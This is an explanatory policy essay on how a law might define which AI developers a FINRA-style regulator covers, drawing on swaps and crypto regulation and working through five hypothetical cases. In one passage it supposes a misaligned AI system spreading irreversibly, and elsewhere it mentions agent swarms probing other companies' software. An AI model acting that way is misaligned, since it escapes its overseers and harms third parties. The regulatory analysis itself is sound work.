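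*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) argues that a private regulator modelled on FINRA could work faster than a government agency and hire better engineers, who cost about $1 million a year each. It could also be more independent, because the president couldn't dismiss its board. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let him dismiss the leaders of nearly all independent agencies.

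Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body of this kind, with independent technical experts and federal supervision, and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was considering in July.

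The proposals differ on who would supervise the new body. Bloomberg reported that Bessent's version would answer to the SEC. By September, the law professor Gadinis described the Treasury's plan as reporting to a Treasury official in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Thomas prefers a new supervisor built from CAISI, the federal testing centre, because the SEC has no expertise in cyber or biological threats.

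In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator of this type. They haven't yet. A draft executive order circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Thomas thinks that an executive order could start a voluntary version of the regulator, but that only Congress could fully establish it and make membership compulsory.

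Senate Majority Leader John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, according to Gadinis, and in October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on lessons from financial regulation, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of the system but not all of it.

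### Who would have to join?

FINRA regulates brokers and dealers, but it doesn't decide who counts as one. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker, roughly, as someone in the business of trading securities for other people, and a dealer as someone in the business of trading them for its own account. The SEC and the courts settle doubtful cases. Both definitions depend on what a firm does and on what counts as a security, so a dispute over whether a crypto token is a security can become a dispute over whether a firm must join FINRA.

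AI law has no equivalent of "broker", so Congress would have to write one. Thomas would start by requiring any organisation that maintains a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP to join the body. A company that kept one such model would have to stay a member even if its later models were efficient enough to fall below the threshold. But a laboratory whose models were each trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP would stay outside, however capable those models were, with no duties under the body's rules and no vote on them.

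Thomas would let the supervisor change the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. The supervisor could also designate companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid membership. The industry body could advise but not decide, because its members would want to draw the line to suit themselves. A large company might want a low threshold so that smaller rivals had to pay for audits, or a high one so that those rivals couldn't vote.

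This division is sensible, but it gives up some of the independence that makes the plan attractive. The president could dismiss the officials who decided which companies had to follow the rules, though not the board that wrote them. A president who wanted to exempt a favoured company could press the supervisor to raise the threshold. Congress could make that harder by setting a minimum and maximum for the threshold and requiring published reasons for any change.

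Gadinis prefers to copy accounting, where an independent board writes the financial reporting standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them. That wouldn't settle which companies are covered either, because legislators and government regulators, rather than the board, decide who has to use the standards.

### Lobbying and notice

Singer, Bateman and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective AI policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed to serious risks. A power to revise definitions makes acting early less risky because mistakes can be corrected. But companies may use every revision to ask for a weaker rule.

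California's experience suggests that keeping the power in the Legislature doesn't stop lobbying from weakening the rules. Opponents of SB 53 got legislators to raise the revenue threshold, lower the penalty and remove the Attorney General's power. An agency that revises a definition every year does give lobbyists more opportunities, and fewer people may be watching. It is also hard to tell whether a change is an update or a concession, as with the supercomputer limit. Faster computers had made the old limit obsolete, but the administration also wanted to keep American manufacturers competitive.

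The FRONTIER Act's one-way power would make lobbying more tempting, because companies could ask for a change without risking a tighter threshold. California's review has a modest safeguard against lobbying: the Department of Technology plans to publish all the comments with the senders' names.

Quick changes can also be unfair to developers. Suppose a company starts a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in March, when the threshold is 10^26, and an agency lowers it to 10^25 in June. The company can still comply if the law requires only a report at release, but not if it requires precautions from the first day of training. The agency could apply the lower threshold only to runs that start at least six months after the announcement, and use designation for a dangerous model that needs to be covered sooner. Some developers would hurry to start before the change took effect, but they would know which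 threshold applied when they started.

The federal government gave developers much less certainty in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take its new Fable 5 model offline, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. It had acted quickly, but both companies complained that the measures were out of proportion to the risk. Without a published threshold, other developers could not tell whether they might be next.

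A legislature could lower the threshold quickly and still give developers notice by writing a schedule into the law. For example, it could set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for January 2027 and halve it every nine months. Developers would know years ahead that the threshold would be about 6 × 10^24 in January 2030, and lobbyists would have no annual decision to influence. But a schedule based on past progress would fall behind if progress sped up, as OpenAI's loss data suggest it has. It would also eventually cover models that cost less than $20 million to train at today's prices, an outcome David Sacks objects to. An agency would still need the power to depart from the schedule, at least in an emergency.

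## Which lessons from finance carry over to AI?

Being able to change a threshold quickly doesn't help much if the law measures the wrong thing, a problem financial regulators know well. Retail Banker International reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos called financial regulation a blueprint for dealing with AI when he chaired the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper, Paech and Cohen found substantial parallels between the two fields. For example, companies in both know much more than their supervisors do.

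Most of this research is about how to supervise risk, not whom a law should cover, so the following five lessons about coverage are inferences from the disputes over derivatives and digital assets, not findings by these scholars.

- Hybrids defeat exclusive categories. The index participation was partly a future and partly a security, and it failed in the United States because only one agency could approve it.
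- Exclusions are hard to reverse. Congress excluded most swaps in 2000 and brought them back only after a financial crisis.
- Regulators can act without classifying. In 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps without deciding whether they were futures.
- Activity rules still need an object and an exemption. The rules on swap dealing needed a definition of a swap and an $8 billion allowance for small dealers.
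- Common duties lower the stakes of a label. If every token exchange had to keep customers' assets separate, customers would have that protection whether or not a token was a security.

AI will probably produce many hybrids, because people can adapt a language model to even more uses than the tokens that Werbach calls "protean". A hybrid causes little trouble if two agencies can regulate it at once. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would make an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose health officials discover that a hospital's model can help design a pathogen. They could use whatever powers they already had if the model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but if it took more, they would have to persuade the Commerce Department to act. The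 developer might then want its model to count as a frontier model, just as Kalshi wants its contracts to count as swaps.

The EU recently created an exemption that may be hard to reverse. *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (Paech, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone some duties on high-risk AI until 2028, and that systems already in use before the new deadlines will be exempt. Paech argues that delay is never neutral, because markets and business practices settle around a gap in the law. For example, a company that sells a hiring system before the deadline will have an advantage over later rivals and a reason to lobby to keep that advantage.

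The CFTC's method of acting without classifying is harder to copy. Swap dealers welcomed its exemption because it stopped customers from escaping their debts by calling a swap an illegal future. No AI contract becomes void because a model turns out to be a frontier model, so developers have much less reason to accept conditions in return for an exemption. Congress would have to give them a reason, for example by protecting any developer that accepts outside testing from penalties for misjudging whether its model was above the threshold.

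The CFTC also found it hard to define who was carrying out an activity. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, it proposed to license algorithmic traders and impose controls on users and programmers. It later settled for reaffirming that exchanges and intermediaries were responsible for orderly markets, as former commissioner Dan Berkovitz recalled in Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI*. This made it less important to decide which traders were algorithmic, but the CFTC could do it only because futures orders pass through an exchange.

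Common duties have support within the CFTC. In *Commissioner Kristin Johnson's Keynote Address at the University of Chicago Law School*, Johnson (2025) set the Howey test aside and called for markets with similar risks to have the same protections, including separate customer assets, sound governance and identity checks. An equivalent for AI might be a duty to protect a model's parameters from theft and report break-ins. That duty makes as much sense for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

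### Five AI cases

Five cases, with invented figures, show how the triggers differ:

- A leading developer releases one of the year's best models, which took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.
- A firm of 20 people spends $3 million distilling another company's leading model and publishes the copy's parameters.
- A leading developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own AI research.
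- A start-up spends 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then sells access to the result.
- A small company runs a thousand copies of a mid-sized model as cooperating agents for a weekend, looking for weaknesses in other companies' software. The model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The table's compute trigger is California's 10^26 FLOP. The capability trigger is an official test for named dangerous abilities, and the company trigger is the $1 billion in annual research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The activity trigger applies to anyone who publishes a model's parameters, sells access to a model, or runs agents that do AI research or act on other people's systems. It exempts anyone whose agents use less than $1 million of computing a year. Each cell shows the likely coverage, when the company would know, and who could check. These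 are inferences from the triggers' wording, since no court has ruled on such cases.

| Case | Compute | Capability | Company | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leading model | No; before training; chip supplier | Yes, if it has a named ability; after testing; outside testers | Yes; when it sets its budget; auditors | Yes; before release; customers |
| Distilled copy | No; before training; cloud provider | Perhaps; after testing; anyone who downloads it | No; when it sets its budget; auditors | Yes; before publication; anyone who finds it online |
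| Internal research model | Yes; before training; chip supplier | Perhaps; after testing; inspectors with access | Yes; when it sets its budget; auditors | Yes; before the agents start; inspectors with logs |
| Fine-tuned open model | Disputed; after a ruling; original developer | Perhaps; after testing; outside testers | No; when it sets its budget; auditors | Yes; before sale; customers |
| Thousand agents | No; before training; original developer | Perhaps; after testing the whole group; testers with enough computing | No; when it sets its budget; auditors | Narrowly exempt; from its computing bill; cloud provider |

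The activity trigger covers the most cases, but it is easy to write a trigger that fits five known examples. The activity trigger would also cover thousands of harmless businesses that sell access to a model. The company trigger covers both leading developers but none of the smaller firms. The internal model is the only case the compute trigger clearly covers, and even there it may achieve little.

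### The close calls

The start-up that fine-tunes an open model does about 1% of the total training. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model adds fine-tuning to the original training run. On that reading, the finished model took 1.005 × 10^26 FLOP, so the start-up has made a frontier model although the original developer hadn't. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model "using" the stated amount of computing power, and the start-up could argue that it used only 10^24 FLOP. The EU largely avoids this problem with its one-third threshold for companies that modify models.

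The start-up may not even be able to calculate the total number of operations. If the original developer said only that it had used "about 10^26" operations, nobody else could tell whether another 1% would cross the threshold. A duty to test any model before selling access to it would apply whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so the start-up's classification would matter less.

Figures may also be missing for the distilled copy. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate the training text, which the small firm can't calculate if the larger model's developer keeps its number of parameters secret. Rules on stolen models don't clearly help either, because distillation uses a model's answers without taking its parameters. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counts theft of a frontier model's parameters, or unauthorised access to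 them, as a safety incident if it shows an increased risk of critical harm.

The larger developer is best placed to notice distillation because it can see in its logs who is collecting answers in bulk. If it had to report suspicious collection, officials could find out before the copy exists. The activity trigger applies only when the small firm publishes, and a capability test is useful only if someone knows there is a model to test.

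Even if the internal research model is covered, its developer doesn't have to publish a report on it while keeping the model to itself. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a public report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. The bill would still require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend such use in an emergency. In California, a critical incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Counsel Stack.

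Another bill in Congress, the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, uses capability as the trigger for reports. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would cover AI that could greatly shorten the time needed to build more capable systems, if the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. This wording gives developers some reason not to investigate, because a company that never measures how much its model speeds up research can more easily deny knowing.

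The internal model's successors are harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above a compute threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should count because of its origins, and whether it would matter if people had also contributed to the discovery. A rule on automated research avoids these questions because it applies to the research programme, whatever models it produces.

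Counting the compute used to run a model wouldn't fix the compute trigger, as the example of the thousand agents shows. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each agent reads or writes 500 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter per token, a thousand agents would perform 10^17 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^22 over a weekend. That is less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the model. Even a year of continuous work would add only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

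The activity trigger misses them too, because at the earlier invented price of $20 an hour for each agent, the weekend costs $960,000, just under the exemption. An annual spending limit works for a laboratory that runs agents steadily, but not for a short burst of activity by a large group. The drafter could also require anyone who runs more than 100 agents together to give notice. About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face break-in. Testing a single copy wouldn't be enough, because agents can divide up a task that none of them could finish alone.

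The efficient leading model is the easiest case for a company trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a compromise for legislators who want to keep a compute threshold. A developer that trained one model with more than 10^26 FLOP would come under the law, and its duties would then cover all its risky activities. The efficient model would be covered if its developer had also trained one above the threshold, but a developer that never needed more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model would remain outside the law.

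### Where the comparison fails

Finance has a natural unit in money. Regulators can add what a bank owes on swaps to what it owes on loans, and accountants can check the total. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six mechanisms from the Basel III banking rules to AI but admits that an AI developer has nothing like a balance sheet to audit. He proposes a substitute for models that developers use internally:

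effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose the leading model, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.8 for reach, which gives 3.2 × 10^25. The internal research model might score 1 for autonomy but only 0.02 for reach, which gives 4 × 10^24, an eighth as much. A model that could design its own successor would therefore appear much less risky than an ordinary assistant. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and would set a minimum reach score for any model above a capability threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

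AI lacks a reliable unit of risk, so exempting small amounts of activity is less safe than in finance, especially for published models. The lack of such a unit also makes common duties more useful, because they don't require officials to rank every model's danger correctly.

Financial transactions are also easier to see than AI training runs. A swap has two parties, so an inspector who doubts one party's records can check the other's. A training run may involve only one company, and the nearest thing to an outside witness is a chip supplier. Lenders and trading partners also watch a bank and demand better terms if it looks risky, but Mehta finds no similar market check on AI developers. Activity rules are therefore harder to enforce inside an AI company than in the swaps market, even if the activity is well defined.

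Brokers, banks and exchanges do much of the checking in finance. Werbach points out that most supposedly decentralized blockchain services also have central points where regulators can apply rules. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and websites that host models are similar points of control in AI, but a person who has downloaded a model and owns suitable chips can run it without them. The CFTC's solution for algorithmic trading, which relied on exchanges and intermediaries, would therefore work for models that developers keep on their own servers but not for copies already in circulation.

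Financial losses can often be repaid. If a bank fails, an insurer can compensate depositors, and a central bank can lend to other banks to stop a panic. Mehta finds no equivalent for a misaligned AI system that has spread. This makes exclusions from regulation more dangerous in AI than in finance. When Congress brought swaps back under regulation in 2010, the new duties could apply to every later trade. If Congress excluded small AI developers and changed its mind ten years later, it couldn't recall the models they had published in the meantime.

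Irreversible harm also weakens the case for acting without classifying, at least when that means granting exemptions. The CFTC could have withdrawn or tightened its swaps exemption if trading had become dangerous. Withdrawing an exemption from a developer that has already published a dangerous model would achieve much less. Regulators also have less time to notice a mistake because, as Mehta notes, AI capabilities advance over weeks or months while credit cycles take years.

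Some lessons are easier to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. The United States has only five to ten, so officials can ask each one about an unusual model and write duties to suit that model. Hybrids also cause less trouble when an inspector already knows the company. But this advantage applies only to the frontier, and three of the five cases involve small firms.

Financial agencies also had experienced staff and existing powers when new products appeared. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could receive reports of AI incidents and CAISI could evaluate them, but neither can currently require developers to report. A private regulator supervised by a federal agency might fill some of this gap, though the Cato Institute (2026) warns, citing the history of self-regulation in securities, that a neat division of work between the two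 may not last.

Because there is no AI regulator yet, Congress has no old boundary between agencies to protect. It can give agencies overlapping powers and avoid the exclusive jurisdiction that caused trouble over the index participation. Agreeing on what those agencies should do may be harder. Paech observes that financial supervisors could unite around stability after 2008, while digital regulators face political conflicts over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Common duties for AI are therefore most likely to work where these goals conflict least, such as in protecting model parameters and reporting break-ins.

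### Do layered laws reduce disputes or multiply them?

A layered law puts a light duty on many people and heavier duties on a few. Dodd-Frank does this for swaps by requiring reports on every swap and reserving most other duties for dealers. But policymakers largely stopped designating individual nonbank companies and came to treat regulating activities as a substitute, as Kress describes. A layered AI law would both regulate activities and designate individual companies.

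An AI law might require registration from everyone covered by the activity trigger, and outside audits of companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials could also order an audit of any smaller company whose model showed a named dangerous ability. Both leading developers would then be audited, even for the model that fell below the compute threshold. The distilled copy and the fine-tuned model would appear in the register, and officials could decide whether to test them. Whether the law covered the thousand agents would still depend on the wording of its exemption.

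The bottom layer gives officials information before they need it. Before 2008, a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion did much of what banks do, with regulators seeing almost none of it. Paech concludes that governments have to build reporting systems in advance. The FRONTIER Act has three layers, but the lowest starts at 10^26 FLOP, so the government would learn almost nothing about small, efficient models.

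More layers of regulation mean more boundaries to dispute. Suppose registration costs $2,000, an audit costs $2 million, and a requirement for approval before release costs $20 million in lost sales. A company just below the approval line saves $20 million by staying there. Adding the two lower layers doesn't change that saving, so the company has as much reason as before to fight over the approval line. Layering does make a wrong classification less harmful to the public, because officials at least know that the company exists.

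Duties that increase gradually would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. A law could require one more week of outside testing for each doubling of computing power, so that crossing any one threshold mattered little. Mehta proposes something similar, with requirements for testing, isolation and audits that rise with a model's measured risk. Developers would then argue for lower measurements, such as a score of 0.4 for autonomy where an inspector saw 0.5, just as banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. The Basel Committee responded by preventing banks from using their own models to reduce their risk figures below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. AI has no standard method yet. Mehta acknowledges the objection that financial-style ratios could give false assurance, and wants to test his measures in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

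The number of tests a company must meet before a layer applies also matters. Suppose a law uses compute, revenue and spending, and each test covers 90% of the companies that need a duty and 10% of those that don't. If the tests' errors were independent, requiring all three would cover only 73% of the right companies but hardly any of the wrong ones. Requiring any one would cover 99.9% of the right companies and 27% of the wrong ones. Real tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller. Requiring any one test is still better for registration, where mistakes do little harm, while requiring several makes more sense for a burdensome duty. The FRONTIER Act requires all three for its outside audits. A law that does this also needs a way to reach a dangerous company that doesn't meet one of the tests.

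Companies can also move between tiers. The FRONTIER Act would recalculate each developer's revenue and spending on the first day of every month, using the previous 36 months. A developer with $1.01 billion of spending would drop to $990 million if a $30 million month replaced a $50 million month in that period. It could lose its audit duty in March and regain it in May. Congress could prevent this by keeping a company in its tier for at least a year.

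Layering only partly answers David Sacks's complaint about start-ups. Only the biggest spenders would need routine audits, but many start-ups would still have to register, and officials could order an audit of any whose model showed a named dangerous ability. Start-ups might also reasonably worry that the government would add heavier duties once they had registered. Mehta also warns that a hostile government could inherit a reporting system built for a cooperative one and use it to coerce developers. He would restrict how officials use the data and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

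An expiry date would let opponents end the reporting by blocking renewal. Congress could instead make the register permanent and let only the heavier duties expire. Legislators would then still have the information they needed to decide whether to renew those duties.
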